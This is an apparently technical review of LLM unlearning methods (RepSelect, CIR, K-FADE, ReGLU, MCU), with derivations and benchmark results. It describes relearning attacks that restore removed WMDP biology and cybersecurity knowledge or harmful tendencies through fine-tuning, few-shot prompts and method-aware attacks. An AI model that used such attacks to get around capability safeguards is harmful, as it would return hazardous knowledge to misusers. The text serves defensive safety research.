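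Evidence on the premise comes from Sondej and colleagues, who measured how much of the variance in the forget and retain texts lies along the forget set's PCs. At layer 10 of Llama-3.1-8B, on biology texts, the top ten PCs accounted for 19.3% of the variance in the forget texts and 4.5% in the retain texts. The PCs ranked from about 300 to 400 accounted for 5.0% and 3.6%. They also passed leading PCs through the model's output matrix and got general vocabulary of the field and common words such as "the". They take this as proof that the leading directions aren't specific to the forget set at all.

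The figures support a weaker claim. Changing ten directions that hold 4.5% of the retain variance is certainly risky. But the forget texts use the leading directions 4.3 times as much as the retain texts do, and the lower ones only 1.4 times as much, so the leading directions are more characteristic of the forget set. A direction can be common in the forget set because all writing uses it, or because the whole set is about one subject. Counting its use in the retain set can distinguish these cases, but counting only in the forget set can't.

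### RepSelect: two passes and one update

In RepSelect, Sondej and colleagues first train a LoRA adapter on the forget set for one epoch, in the ordinary direction, so that the model produces those texts more readily. Without this step, the unwanted tendency might not appear on a given prompt, and the update would target whatever harmless representations happened to be active. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes a weight matrix $W$, adds the product $BA$ of two thin matrices, and trains only $A$ and $B$. The adapter changes which directions are identified as common, and the 50 leading directions with and without it overlap by only about half.

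With the adapter active, RepSelect goes through the forget set once more and adds up the weight gradients of the negated cross-entropy, without applying any of them. It then discards the adapter. This leaves one matrix $G$ for each MLP weight matrix, and a singular value decomposition (SVD) splits it into

$$G = \sum_i \lambda_i\, u_i \otimes v_i$$

The $v_i$ are mutually perpendicular directions on the input side, the $u_i$ are mutually perpendicular directions on the output side, and the singular values $\lambda_i$ measure how much of $G$ lies along each pair. RepSelect keeps the 512 largest and damps an activation along each of them:

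$$a' = a - \sum_{i=1}^{512} \left(1 - \frac{\lambda_{\min}}{\lambda_i}\right)(a \cdot v_i)\, v_i$$

where $\lambda_{\min}$ is the smallest of the 512. If $\lambda_i$ is 50 times $\lambda_{\min}$, 2% of the component remains. The component with the smallest singular value keeps its full strength, and so does everything outside the 512. Output gradients get the same treatment along the $u_i$.

In practice, RepSelect never touches the individual activations. Write the damping of activations as a matrix $C_a$ and that of output gradients as $C_g$. Both are symmetric and the same for every token, so they come out of the sum:

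$$\sum_t (C_g\, g_t)(C_a\, a_t)^{\top} = C_g \Big(\sum_t g_t a_t^{\top}\Big) C_a = C_g\, G\, C_a$$

Each row of $G$ is a weighted sum of activations and each column is a weighted sum of output gradients, so damping common directions in the rows and columns has the same effect as damping them in the activations and output gradients first. RepSelect can therefore filter one matrix after ordinary backpropagation. It needs no code that intervenes during the forward or backward pass and, unlike CIR, it doesn't need to store activations.

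The directions themselves also come from $G$, which is less obviously justified. Multiplying out gives

$$G^{\top} G = \sum_{s,t} (g_s \cdot g_t)\, a_s a_t^{\top}$$

If the output gradients at different positions were perpendicular, only the terms with $s = t$ would remain. The $v_i$ would then be the uncentred principal components of the activations, with more weight on tokens that have large gradients. Real gradients aren't perpendicular, and Sondej and colleagues found that the 50 leading directions of $G$ overlap by 65% with those from PCA on the activations. They also found that tracking the activations explicitly brought no gain. Because the method skips centring, it needs no separate step for the mean.

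Finally, RepSelect makes a single update, subtracting $\alpha\, C_g G C_a$ from the weights. Because the filtered gradient doesn't depend on the strength $\alpha$, one can store it and try several strengths without repeating the earlier steps.

When the directions come from $G$ itself, the two collapses rescale the same singular values. Damping either side alone multiplies each of the leading 512 singular values $\lambda_i$ by $\lambda_{\min}/\lambda_i$, so they all become $\lambda_{\min}$. Damping both sides turns $\lambda_i$ into $\lambda_{\min}^2/\lambda_i$, which reverses their order, so the strongest component of the original gradient becomes the weakest of the 512.

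Suppose both capitals are in the forget set and their output gradients are $(1, 0)$ for France and $(0, 1)$ for Spain. Then

$$G = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 1 & 0 \\ 3 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

with singular values of about 4.4 and 1. The larger one belongs to a direction that is mostly the shared feature. Multiplying $G$ by France's activation gives $(10, 9)$, so France's output moves almost as far along Spain's gradient as along its own. Damping both sides changes the singular values to about 0.23 and 1, and the same multiplication now gives $(1, 0)$. For Spain it gives $(0, 1)$.

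A third capital, outside the forget set, is less well protected. Its activation along these three entries is $(3, 0, 0)$, and its shift falls from $(9, 9)$ to about $(0.5, 0.5)$. But France's shift also falls, so the third capital still moves about two thirds as far as France. As with CIR's mean, the protection improves when the forget set covers more capitals.

### Why the retain set and squared singular values

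Sondej and colleagues ran their main experiments with the procedure above. After follow-up tests, they now recommend taking the SVD of the retain set's weight gradient instead, and dividing by $\lambda_i^2$ rather than $\lambda_i$. They point out that this variant approximates the update that lowers the forgetting loss most for a fixed amount of damage to the retain set.

Let $G$ be the gradient of the forgetting loss at one weight matrix. A small change $\Delta$ in the weights changes that loss by $\langle G, \Delta \rangle$. For a retain token with activation $a$ and output gradient $g$, the same change moves the layer's output by $\Delta a$ and the token's loss by $g^{\top} \Delta a$. These effects can be positive or negative and would partly cancel in an average, so the measure of damage squares them:

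$$D(\Delta) = \tfrac{1}{2}\, \mathbb{E}_r\big[(g^{\top} \Delta\, a)^2\big]$$

If the gradients $g$ come from tokens sampled from the model's own predictions, this is, to second order and treating positions separately, the KL divergence between the model's predictions before and after the change. Assuming that activations and output gradients are independent, the average splits into

$$D(\Delta) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\, \mathrm{tr}\big(\Sigma_g\, \Delta\, \Sigma_a\, \Delta^{\top}\big), \qquad \Sigma_a = \mathbb{E}_r[a a^{\top}], \quad \Sigma_g = \mathbb{E}_r[g g^{\top}]$$

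To minimise $\langle G, \Delta \rangle$ while keeping $D$ below a limit, add $D$ with a Lagrange multiplier $\mu$ and set the derivative to zero:

$$G + \mu\, \Sigma_g\, \Delta\, \Sigma_a = 0 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \Delta = -\frac{1}{\mu}\, \Sigma_g^{-1}\, G\, \Sigma_a^{-1}$$

The best update is therefore the forget gradient with each component divided by the retain set's variance along that direction, on both sides. Let $R$ be the retain set's accumulated gradient. By the same expansion as for $G^{\top}G$, the matrix $R^{\top}R$ is roughly proportional to $\Sigma_a$ if the output gradients at different positions are nearly perpendicular. Its eigenvalues are $\lambda_i^2$, where $\lambda_i$ are the singular values of $R$, so these correspond to the variances. The damping factor becomes $\lambda_{\min}^2/\lambda_i^2$, and any constant of proportionality cancels.

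Suppose the retain texts have a variance of 9 along the shared axis and 0.1 along the France axis. This example rescales only the activation side, again starting from $(3, 1, 0)$, and keeps the France entry at 1. Dividing by the singular values, which are square roots of the variances, shrinks the shared entry from 3 to about 0.32. The update then shifts Spain's output by 0.95 and France's by 1.95, so the spillover falls from 90% to 49%. Dividing by the variances instead shrinks the shared entry to 0.033 and the spillover to 9%.

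The damage grows with the square of the change, so a small change along the shared axis does very little damage and still helps lower the probability of "Paris". The solution to this problem therefore keeps a small change along that axis, although removing it completely, as in CIR, would bring the spillover to zero.

The derivation is a good reason to prefer the retain set, but the method follows it only loosely. The output gradients for related facts look similar, so they are far from perpendicular. A single SVD also gives both sides the same singular values, although the variances of activations and of output gradients can follow different patterns. The formula would also amplify directions that hardly appear in retain texts, whereas RepSelect leaves all directions outside the top 512 unchanged because its estimates of them are poor.

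This variant also replaces CIR's premise with a safer one. It assumes only that changing a direction common in the retain texts harms what the model should retain. This helps when the goal is to unlearn a tendency. In the flattery data that Sondej and colleagues use, each retain text answers the same prompt as a forget text, but impartially. The filter therefore damps the directions for the topic and format of the answer, which are common in the retain set, but not the direction for flattery, which is uncommon there however often it occurs in the forget set.

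### Constraining the update in other ways

In *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era*, McKinney, Thudi and colleagues (2026) solve the same constrained problem more directly. Their method, K-FADE, estimates $\Sigma_a$ and $\Sigma_g$ on the retain set, adds a small constant so that they can be inverted safely, and multiplies the forget gradient by both inverses. It takes a few large steps this way, re-estimating the matrices each time and scaling each step to cause about the same KL divergence. An optional extra pass over the retain texts corrects the variances, which relaxes the assumption that activations and gradients are independent.

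Sondej and colleagues say RepSelect differs from K-FADE and similar methods because those methods define the protected directions from the retain set only. That distinction holds for the version they tested, but their recommended variant also uses only the retain set. The remaining differences are the adapter, the low-compute estimate from one SVD, and the decision to stop at 512 directions. McKinney and colleagues found that including the forget set in the estimate generally made the update less specific, which is consistent with the switch to the retain set.

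On Zephyr-7B, eight K-FADE steps lowered accuracy on WMDP's biology questions from 64.3% to 30.1%, about the same as RMU's 30.4%. K-FADE changed unrelated outputs less, with an average KL divergence from the original model of 0.029 on 30,000 general instructions, compared with 0.053 for RMU, although MMLU accuracy was nearly the same (57.2% and 57.5%). McKinney and colleagues acknowledge that later fine-tuning still weakens the unlearning, and suggest storing the update and adding it again afterwards.

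In *Geometric-disentanglement Unlearning*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) work instead with the gradients of whole retain texts, and remove the part of the forget gradient that lies in their span. They prove that a small update leaves the loss on every retain text unchanged, to first order, if and only if it is perpendicular to all of the retain gradients. Among such updates, the projected gradient lowers the forgetting loss fastest. Their measure of angles accounts for how optimisers such as Adam rescale individual weights. The projection works with any forgetting loss, and each step uses the gradients from a small batch of retain texts.

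The guarantee covers only the retain texts whose gradients go into the projection. Suppose the example also includes Italy, with a fourth entry that makes its activation $(3, 0, 0, 1)$. All output gradients are equal, and the retain batch contains only the Spanish sentence.

| Update built from | Shift for France (to be forgotten) | Shift for Spain (in the retain batch) | Shift for Italy (in neither set) |
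|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 10 | 9 | 9 |
| Gradient projected off the Spanish one | 1.9 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Gradient with the shared axis removed | 1 | 0 | 0 |

After the projection, Italy still moves almost half as far as France, because a single retain gradient isn't enough to identify which part of it is shared. With ten capitals in the batch, Italy's shift falls to 0.1 and France's to 1.1. The last row assumes that the filter uses the exact shared axis, and finding that axis also requires many texts.

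In a real weight matrix, the number of directions matters more. Projecting the update off the gradients of $k$ retain texts rules out at most $k$ directions. CIR projects out 24 input directions and 36 output directions, which rules out every change that reads from any of those inputs or writes to any of those outputs. In a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, that is about 245,000 directions out of 16.8 million. In Sondej and Yang's masking test, filtering rows and columns left much less disruption than filtering single weights, which also suggests that the number of directions matters. But masking single weights differs from projecting off a set of gradients, so the test doesn't establish how well that projection works.

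Zhou and colleagues compute the retain gradients from the KL divergence to the original model. This divergence is at its minimum before the first training step, so its gradient is zero and the projection has nothing to remove until the model has drifted.

The results depend heavily on the setting. On TOFU's task of forgetting 10% of the authors, adding the projection to SimNPO on a one-billion-parameter Llama model lowered extraction strength, which measures how easily the model reproduces a text, from 0.18 to 0.11 on the forget set and raised it from 0.46 to 0.54 on the retain set. On WMDP's cybersecurity questions, adding it to SimNPO changed accuracy only from 41.9% to 41.8%. Adding it to weighted gradient ascent prevented much of the damage to MMLU accuracy, which was 55.0% instead of 25.5%, but it also prevented much of the forgetting, as accuracy on the cybersecurity questions was 38.2%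 instead of 24.6%.

Other methods use importance to choose which weights to change. FILA and VILA, which unlearn through a LoRA adapter, estimate each weight's Fisher information, which is its average squared gradient. FILA divides the estimate on the forget set by the estimate on the retain set and initialises the adapter from the weights where this ratio is high. VILA refines the estimate. Xiao, Mo and colleagues (2026), in *Representation-Guided Parameter-Efficient LLM Unlearning*, object that superposition makes one weight serve many concepts, so few weights matter only for the forget set. The outer product also shows the problem, because for a single token the squared gradient of the weight in row $i$ and column $j$ is $g_i^2 a_j^2$, which describes a pair of neurons and not the combinations of neurons that make up a feature.

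Their alternative, ReGLU, works with the covariances of a layer's outputs $h = W_0 x$ on the two sets:

$$\mathrm{Cov}_{\Delta} = (1 - \beta)\,\mathrm{Cov}_F - \beta\,\mathrm{Cov}_R$$

where $\beta$ sets how much the retain set counts. The adapter starts from the leading eigenvectors of this matrix, along which forget texts vary a lot and retain texts little. During training, the penalty $\lVert B^{\top} P \rVert^2$ keeps what the adapter writes, through its matrix $B$, away from the main directions $P$ of the retain outputs. The penalty acts only on the output side, so it doesn't limit which texts activate the adapter.

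ReGLU and the tested version of RepSelect treat the leading forget directions in nearly opposite ways. RepSelect damps them the most. In a layer's inputs, the ten leading directions together hold 19.3% of the forget variance but only 4.5% of the retain variance. If the layer's outputs are similar, ReGLU would often start from these directions. The derivation above doesn't fully support either rule. It implies dividing the gradient along such directions by their retain variance, which lowers their weight but doesn't depend on how common they are in the forget set.

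Xiao and colleagues tested ReGLU on TOFU with Llama-2-7B, using the logarithm of forget quality as the score (higher is better). With a loss that replaces the answer with the next most likely token, the average score was −2.4 for ReGLU, −6.9 for FILA and −11.3 with neither. With Gradient Difference, the scores were −8.9, −9.7 and −10.1, respectively. The choice of directions evidently helps much more with some losses than with others.

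Filters that rely on averages over a retain set give little protection to close neighbours of the target. A few facts about France that the model should keep barely affect a covariance computed from thousands of general texts, so the filter lets the update change a feature that only those facts use. *Machine Unlearning Under Retain–Forget Entanglement* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) treats such neighbours separately. Its first phase raises the loss on the forget set while maintaining accuracy on less related retained examples. The second phase restores accuracy on the closely related ones with projected gradient steps.

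Those repairs could bring back some of the forgotten examples while the average loss on the forget set stayed high. Cheng and colleagues therefore add a penalty based on the 2-Wasserstein distance, which compares the whole distribution on the forget set with a fixed reference. They prove a bound on forget-set accuracy after the update, which ordinary projected gradient descent lacks. They study a classifier with known superclasses, which make it easy to identify the retained examples close to the forgotten ones. To unlearn a fact in a language model, someone would first have to find the retained examples close to it.

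## Whether selective updates survive relearning

Filtering an update protects other knowledge, but further training could still bring back the forgotten fact. Most of the evidence comes from a test that Deeb and Roger introduced in 2024, when they showed that training on separate facts restores supposedly unlearned ones.

### Retraining on separate facts

An attack that retrains a model on the forgotten facts is hard to interpret, because the model could be learning them again. Deeb and Roger avoid this problem by splitting the forget set into two parts, T and V, and choosing facts so that knowing some doesn't help in guessing the others. The developer unlearns both parts. The attacker then fine-tunes the model on T and tests it on V. If accuracy on V rises well above what T alone could teach, the information must still have been in the weights.

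One dataset, Years, contains questions about the dates of major 20th-century events. Others come from WMDP and from unrelated groups of MMLU subjects. The attacker trains the model on 628 questions and tests it on 157. Unlearning uses plain sentences and the attack uses multiple-choice questions, because a method should remove the fact, not just one phrasing of it. The recovery rates above 88% for pretrained knowledge come from this test on Llama 3 8B, where each method was allowed to lower accuracy on retained questions by at most 5%.

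That limit doesn't explain the result. When Deeb and Roger strengthened RMU until accuracy on the retained questions fell to 25%, accuracy on Years was still high after retraining.

They also checked whether the attack can uncover facts that a model hides individually. They taught a model random birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, then ran Gradient Difference on only the second half, so the birthdays had to remain in the earlier layers. The retain set consisted of other people's birthdays, so the model had to hide particular people's birthdays rather than birthdays in general. Accuracy on the forget set fell to 35%, and retraining quickly raised it to 83%. They acknowledge that it's unclear whether knowledge hidden by ordinary unlearning behaves the same way.

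### Forgetting that comes with disruption

Sondej and Yang think the recovery happens because unlearning damaged shared features. For example, if unlearning France's capital weakens the feature for "a city name comes next", retraining on the capitals of Spain and Italy would repair that feature, and the model would answer "Paris" again. If this explanation is right, a relearning attack should mainly reverse forgetting that came with such damage.

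They tested this with 50 unlearning runs, each followed by the same fine-tuning attack. In every run, they recorded accuracy on WMDP just before the loss on the retain set had risen by 0.1%, then continued unlearning. The attack restored some of the lost accuracy but never raised it above the recorded level, so the forgetting from before that point survived. Forgetting after that point was usually reversible.

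A 0.1% rise in loss is tiny, such as from 2.000 to 2.002. Sondej and Yang found this threshold by trial and error, as the highest one for which the pattern held, so the same runs can't also confirm it. In every run, the forgetting without disruption also came first, and early updates might last longer for some other reason. They also use the threshold to explain Deeb and Roger's results, saying that Deeb and Roger allowed a 5% disruption of the retain loss. But the 5% limit was on accuracy, so the two percentages aren't comparable.

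Later evidence is mixed. Sondej and colleagues found that longer unlearning runs forget more before an attack but hold up less well after it, which fits the idea. However, *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* includes a run of RMU with CIR's filter that raised the loss on Wikipedia text by 10%, about a hundred times the threshold, though on a different measure of disruption. Accuracy on Years fell from 68.4% to 30.7%, and the attack raised it only to 37.4%, so most of the forgetting survived. Disruption may well be a warning sign, but the 0.1% threshold doesn't hold in general.

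### CIR on WMDP

For the main test of CIR, Sondej and Yang used Llama-3.1-8B and WMDP questions that the model answers better than chance, 112 on biology and 165 on cybersecurity. They unlearned all the facts, retrained the model on 80% of them for 100 epochs and tested it on the remaining 20%, which is only about 22 biology and 33 cybersecurity questions.

Sondej and Yang compared CIR with two baselines, Gradient Difference and Circuit Breakers. They stopped CIR when the loss on Wikipedia text had risen by 0.1%. Under that limit neither baseline lowered accuracy by more than one percentage point, so they allowed the baselines a 3% rise and tuned them again. CIR still reduced post-attack accuracy 80 times as much as the better baseline on biology and 30 times as much on cybersecurity.

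These ratios are large because the baselines had almost no lasting effect. The model starts at roughly 64% on this kind of biology question and guessing gives 25%, so a factor of 80 means the better baseline left accuracy about half a point lower after the attack. With a denominator this small, a single changed answer could shift the ratio a great deal.

The filter also accounts for only part of the result. Without retain training, accuracy after the attack was 51% on biology and 41% on cybersecurity, so CIR still helped but was much weaker, at least on biology. Raising CIR's own limit to 1% added little lasting forgetting. The probability of generating the answer continued to fall before the attack, so accuracy hadn't simply reached its floor.

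Some of the accuracy regained on cybersecurity may not reflect recovered knowledge. Sondej and Yang suspect that some questions are easy to guess without knowing the answer. The correct answer was the longest option in 11 of the 21 questions where the attack raised accuracy, compared with 1 of the 7 others. With so few questions to compare, this is only a hint.

*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, by a separate team, provides more convincing support. In its biology experiments with CIR's loss on MLP outputs, the filter made the model much harder to restore, with accuracy after the attack reaching 29.7% rather than 58.8%. The filter also limited the damage to the model, since loss on Wikipedia text rose by 0.1% with the filter and 36% without it.

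### RepSelect in fifteen settings

Sondej and colleagues tested RepSelect more broadly, on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, a mixture-of-experts model that activates only some of its weights for each token. They used it to remove five targets separately from each model: WMDP biology, WMDP cybersecurity, RWKU facts about ten famous people, replies that encourage animal abuse, and flattery.

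The experiment compared RepSelect with Gradient Difference, NPO, SimNPO, RMU and UNDIAL. The relearning attack was ten epochs of fine-tuning on held-out examples. Each method had 30 trials to find the settings that best withstood this attack while keeping disruption within a KL divergence of 0.01. The score is the highest average per-token probability of the target answer reached in any epoch.

In each of the 15 combinations, RepSelect lowered this probability 4 to 40 times as much as the best baseline, with a median of 10. On Llama-3.1-8B and WMDP biology, the probability after the attack was 16.8% without unlearning, 14.8% with NPO and 3.8% with RepSelect. NPO thus lowered it by 2 percentage points and RepSelect by 13, which is 6.5 times as much. As with CIR, the multiples are large partly because the baselines achieved so little.

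For their main comparison, Sondej and colleagues averaged the ten best of the 30 trials, selected by the same score that they report. This inflates the scores of every method, and could do so most for a method whose results vary most between trials. They therefore repeated the comparison with the median trial, where most baselines had almost no effect and RepSelect kept most of its advantage.

They also checked what the model writes when it sees only the question. During the attack, the share of the reference answer's words that appeared in its biology answers peaked at 28.3% without unlearning, 25.2% with NPO and 16.9% with RepSelect. A model that never learned the facts would probably still match some common words, but the study has no such model for comparison. Overlap on ordinary biology text barely changed (30.8% with RepSelect and 31.3% originally).

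Because the budget of 0.01 might favour a method designed to cause little disruption, Sondej and colleagues reran the biology comparison on Llama with budgets from 0.003 to 0.3. RepSelect's answer probability after the attack fell from 7.7% at the smallest budget to 0.5% at the largest, while every baseline stayed above 11% at every budget.

RepSelect's extra forgetting eventually came with a large drop in MMLU score. The original model scored 71.3% in this test, and RepSelect scored between 68.7% and 70.4% at budgets up to 0.03. Its score then fell to 61.4% at 0.1 and 49.4% at 0.3. Some of the missing answers at those two budgets could be due to general damage to the model.

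### Why the animal-abuse result is weaker

RepSelect had much less lasting effect on the model's tendency to encourage animal abuse. On Llama it lowered the probability per token of such replies from 15.6% to 12.8%, but the attack raised it to 17.8%, higher than in the original model before any fine-tuning. Sondej and colleagues compare the unlearned model after the attack with the original model after the same attack, and report a relative reduction of 13%, compared with 77% in the biology example.

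They argue that even a 13% reduction matters, since the score is per token. Over a reply of 50 tokens, $0.87^{50}$ is about 0.001, so the probability of the whole reply would fall to a thousandth of its original value. This calculation is misleading as a measure of a tendency, because it covers one exact reply and a model can encourage cruelty in many other words. At a probability of 20% per token, even a model that readily encourages cruelty would give one particular 50-token reply a probability of about $10^{-35}$.

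But the attack is also a harsher test here, because training on hundreds of abusive replies teaches the general tendency even to a model that never had it. Learning Spain's capital, by contrast, doesn't reveal France's. So the high score after the attack doesn't show whether the old tendency survived or the attack created a new one. The right comparison would be a model that had never seen such replies, but the experiment doesn't include one. Deeb and Roger make a similar point about capabilities such as coding, which they say their test doesn't cover because the training and test examples share too much.

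Even so, the baselines did worse. Several produced about as much forgetting as RepSelect before the attack, but one epoch of retraining reversed almost all of it.

### Which parts of RepSelect matter

Removing the collapse step leaves plain gradient ascent, which barely unlearned anything within the disruption budget. Every version of the collapse did better except one, which filtered only the output gradients, using directions from the retain set.

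When Sondej and colleagues damped directions from the forget set, robustness improved as the number of directions rose to 128 and changed little between 128 and 1,024. For the version they now recommend, filtering both activations and output gradients beat filtering either one alone in 14 of 15 combinations. On the RWKU facts with Qwen, the answer probability after the attack was 23.8% with directions from the retain set and 37.5% with directions from the forget set. On WMDP, the two sources differed by no more than 0.8 points.

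The LoRA adapter, which brings out the unwanted behaviour before RepSelect computes the update, had no effect on WMDP. Leaving it out reduced the improvement on RWKU, flattery and animal abuse by 14 to 66%. The adapter's purpose explains the reduction for flattery and animal abuse, but the reason is less obvious for the RWKU facts.

Running RepSelect for several epochs was not consistently better than a single update. On animal abuse, a forget set of ten examples gave over half of the maximum effect, and 90 examples gave all of it.

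The most informative ablation restricts the update to one band of principal components at a time, such as only the leading ones or everything beyond the first 1,024. Updating lower-variance bands generally produced more forgetting before the relearning attack, and the attack reversed less of it. With Qwen on animal abuse, updating high-variance bands produced more forgetting at first, but the attack reversed more of it, so choosing a band by its pre-attack score would have favored the less robust option.

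### Prompts, rounding and attackers who know the method

An attacker without access to the weights can still put worked examples in the prompt. With five examples before each question, RepSelect scored 0.1% on biology with Llama, compared with 14.8% for SimNPO, the best baseline, and 29.4% for RMU. On animal abuse, RepSelect scored 1.3%, only slightly better than Gradient Difference at 2.0%.

However, the biology figure is strangely close to zero. Sondej and colleagues label it as accuracy, but random guessing among four options would score about 25%. If the label is right, the model must be avoiding the correct answer or no longer following the format, and a model that simply lacked the knowledge would do neither. Elsewhere they describe the score as the probability of the correct answer, which would make a value near zero less surprising.

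They also tried several other ways of bringing the biology answers back in Llama, using models from the main test.

| Test after unlearning | No unlearning | NPO | RepSelect |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.0% | 13.7% | 2.0% |
| Fine-tuning on separate facts from the same set | 16.8% | 14.8% | 3.8% |
| Fine-tuning on ordinary biology web text | 16.6% | 14.2% | 2.1% |
| Fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia text | 16.3% | 13.7% | 2.0% |
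| Rounding the weights to 8 bits | 16.2% | 13.8% | 2.0% |
| Rounding the weights to 4 bits | 14.7% | 14.0% | 1.9% |

Rounding and harmless fine-tuning hardly affected RepSelect. But they hardly affected NPO either, since it had little forgetting to lose.

Two further attacks use knowledge of how RepSelect works. One applies RepSelect's own damping to each retraining step, to concentrate the changes where RepSelect made its edit. The other removes the top 512 directions entirely and trains only in the remaining directions. Both recovered less than ordinary fine-tuning, with the second reaching 2.7% on biology, compared with 3.8% for ordinary fine-tuning.

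Sondej and colleagues conclude that knowing the method gives an attacker no advantage. That is true of these two attacks, but an attacker who trains on separate facts has little reason to expect help from directions those facts don't share. Other attacks, such as searching for directions in which the original and unlearned models differ, might exploit the method better. Sondej and colleagues invite other researchers to try more adaptive attacks.

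### What makes a direction safe to edit

Sondej and colleagues explain RepSelect's results by saying that the leading directions hold content common to forget and retain texts, while the lower directions are specific to the forget set. Their measurements support only the claim about the leading directions.

The leading directions are more specific to the forget texts, with a ratio of forget variance to retain variance of 4.3, compared with 1.4 for the lower directions. But editing the leading directions also affects retain texts more, because retain texts vary much more along them.

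Another of their measurements supports this. They subtracted the average retain activation from the average forget activation, which gives the direction that best separates the two on average. In three smaller models, high-variance components aligned with this direction 22 to 75 times as closely as low-variance ones. Forget texts activated the high-variance components more strongly than retain texts did, and the reverse was true for the low-variance components.

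The sentences that activate each component most strongly fit the explanation better. For the leading components, these sentences tend to concern broad themes, and for a low-ranked one they include very detailed facts. But one of the low-ranked components also responds to a plain textbook classification, and such examples can't establish what a direction represents.

"Low-impact" would be a better name for the low-variance directions, since changing them should have little effect on retain texts. Activations on retain texts barely vary along these directions, whether or not activations on forget texts vary more.

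This explains the low disruption but not the robustness. To explain robustness, Sondej and colleagues compared the unlearning updates with the update produced by relearning. When they fine-tuned a model on forget data for 50 steps, 34% of the update's squared size, counted within the components they analysed, lay along the leading 50 components. The share was 33 to 41% for the unlearning baselines and about 6% for RepSelect. They argue that the baselines change the same components that an attacker uses to recover the knowledge.

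The overlap is suggestive, but RepSelect's low overlap follows from its design, and two thirds of the attacker's update lay outside the leading 50 directions. A correlation between overlap and reversal also doesn't show that one causes the other. The band experiment is stronger evidence because it changes only where the update goes and measures what the attack recovers. It supports editing low-variance directions whether or not they belong to the forget set.

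### What Proposition 1 guarantees

Sondej and colleagues also give a mathematical argument. For one MLP weight matrix, let $G$ be the accumulated gradient on the forget set, with singular values $\lambda_i$, and let $P_\perp$ be the projection that removes its top $k$ input directions. Proposition 1 assumes that the unlearning update lies entirely in the directions that remain, and that the attacker's update is proportional to the forget gradient:

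$$\Delta W_{\text{attack}} = c\,G$$

The share of the attacker's update that falls in the edited directions is then

$$\epsilon_k = \frac{\lVert \Delta W_{\text{attack}}\, P_\perp \rVert^2}{\lVert \Delta W_{\text{attack}} \rVert^2} = \frac{\sum_{i>k} \lambda_i^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

The proof is short because the projection deletes the first $k$ terms of the singular value decomposition and the constant $c$ cancels. In the earlier example of France's and Spain's capitals, the squared singular values were 19 and 1. Removing the leading direction leaves $\epsilon_1 = 1/20$, so only 5% of the attack would overlap with the edit.

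The assumption about the attacker would hold for a single gradient step on data with the same statistics, starting from the original model, but a real attacker starts from the unlearned model, takes many steps and trains on different facts. RepSelect only damps the leading directions, so its update doesn't quite satisfy the other assumption either. A corollary guarantees no overlap for an attacker who trains a small LoRA adapter, but only if the adapter's input directions lie entirely within the top $k$.

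The proposition is also about the weights, but an evaluator cares about the answer, which an attack can restore without undoing the edit. Suppose that both capitals use the same output, with activations $(3, 1, 0)$ for France and $(3, 0, 1)$ for Spain, and that unlearning changed the weights by $(0, -10, -10)$. Each output falls by 10, and the shared first weight is unchanged. An attacker who retrains on Spain alone adds $(3, 0, 1)$ to the weights, which raises Spain's output by 10. It also raises France's by 9, although the weight on France's own feature doesn't change.

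Questions about real capitals have different answers, so strengthening "Madrid" would help "Paris" only to the extent that their output gradients overlap. This is a reason to expect selective edits to survive an attack that uses separate facts. But the protection comes from the differences between the attacker's facts and the forgotten one, and $\epsilon_k$ does not include those differences. An attacker who had the forgotten fact could always teach it to the model again.

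### The same pattern in the hidden states

*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* reaches a similar conclusion from changes in the hidden states. Let $h_o$, $h_u$ and $h_r$ be a representation in the original model, after unlearning and after relearning. For a principal component $v_k$, the recovery ratio is

$$\frac{\langle h_u - h_r,\, v_k\rangle}{\langle h_u - h_o,\, v_k\rangle}$$

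A ratio of 1 means that relearning completely reversed the change along $v_k$. After gradient ascent on Llama-3.1-8B, most of the change lay along the dominant components, and their recovery ratios were often above 0.9. The minor components changed less and recovered less. The pattern was the same for NPO, RMU and the loss on MLP outputs.

The paper derives this from a linear approximation of training. If $\sigma_k^2$ is the variance along a component, Theorem 1 says that the squared change from unlearning is roughly proportional to $\sigma_k^2$. Theorem 2 says that after $T$ steps of relearning,

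$$\text{recovery ratio}_k \approx 1 - e^{-c\,\sigma_k^2\,T}$$

with some positive constant $c$. Take a dominant component with 100 times the variance of a minor one. By the time an attack has reversed 99% of the change along the dominant component, it has reversed only 4.5% of the change along the minor one.

The paper extends the idea to weight updates to explain why CIR works. Suppose the attacker's texts have variance $\alpha_i$ along an input direction of a weight matrix and their output gradients have variance $\beta_j$ along an output direction. If an edit links these two directions, the attack reverses it at a rate proportional to $\alpha_i\beta_j$ near the original weights. If a filter moves the edit to directions with a tenth of the variance on both the input and output sides, the attack needs about a hundred times as many steps. This would also explain why RepSelect benefits from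 filtering both sides.

These derivations rest on strong approximations. They treat the network as linear, and the weight version assumes that the attack returns the model to its original weights, although the attacker trains only on T. The proof of Theorem 1 also treats RMU's target as a small random disturbance. In the early layers where RMU is applied, the target is a fixed vector longer than the original hidden state, so the proof doesn't really cover that case, although the RMU experiments do show the pattern.

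Minor Component Unlearning (MCU) puts the result to use. Before computing the forgetting loss, it removes the mean and the leading components from the representation. With $\mathcal{P}$ for that projection, $m$ for an MLP output and $m^0$ for the same output in the original model, its version of CIR's loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MCU}} = \mathbb{E}_f\left[\mathrm{ReLU}\left(\frac{\mathcal{P}m \cdot \mathcal{P}m^0}{\lVert \mathcal{P}m^0 \rVert^2}\right)\right]$$

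The following results show Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy before and after retraining on separate facts. All the unlearned models use the loss on MLP outputs. SAM (sharpness-aware minimisation) is an older technique that computes each update at slightly perturbed weights, so that small later changes are less likely to undo it.

| Added to the loss | WMDP cybersecurity | WMDP biology | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
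| Original model, no unlearning | 57.6% | 64.0% | 68.4% |
| Nothing | 27.3% → 55.8% | 29.9% → 58.8% | 27.0% → 51.5% |
| MCU | 26.0% → 52.0% | 29.1% → 57.5% | 29.0% → 49.5% |
| CIR | 20.2% → 37.2% | 22.1% → 29.7% | 32.7% → 39.4% |
| CIR and MCU | 25.9% → 31.6% | 22.8% → 26.4% | 25.9% → 30.9% |
| CIR and SAM | 26.2% → 28.5% | 25.9% → 31.4% | 26.6% → 36.9% |

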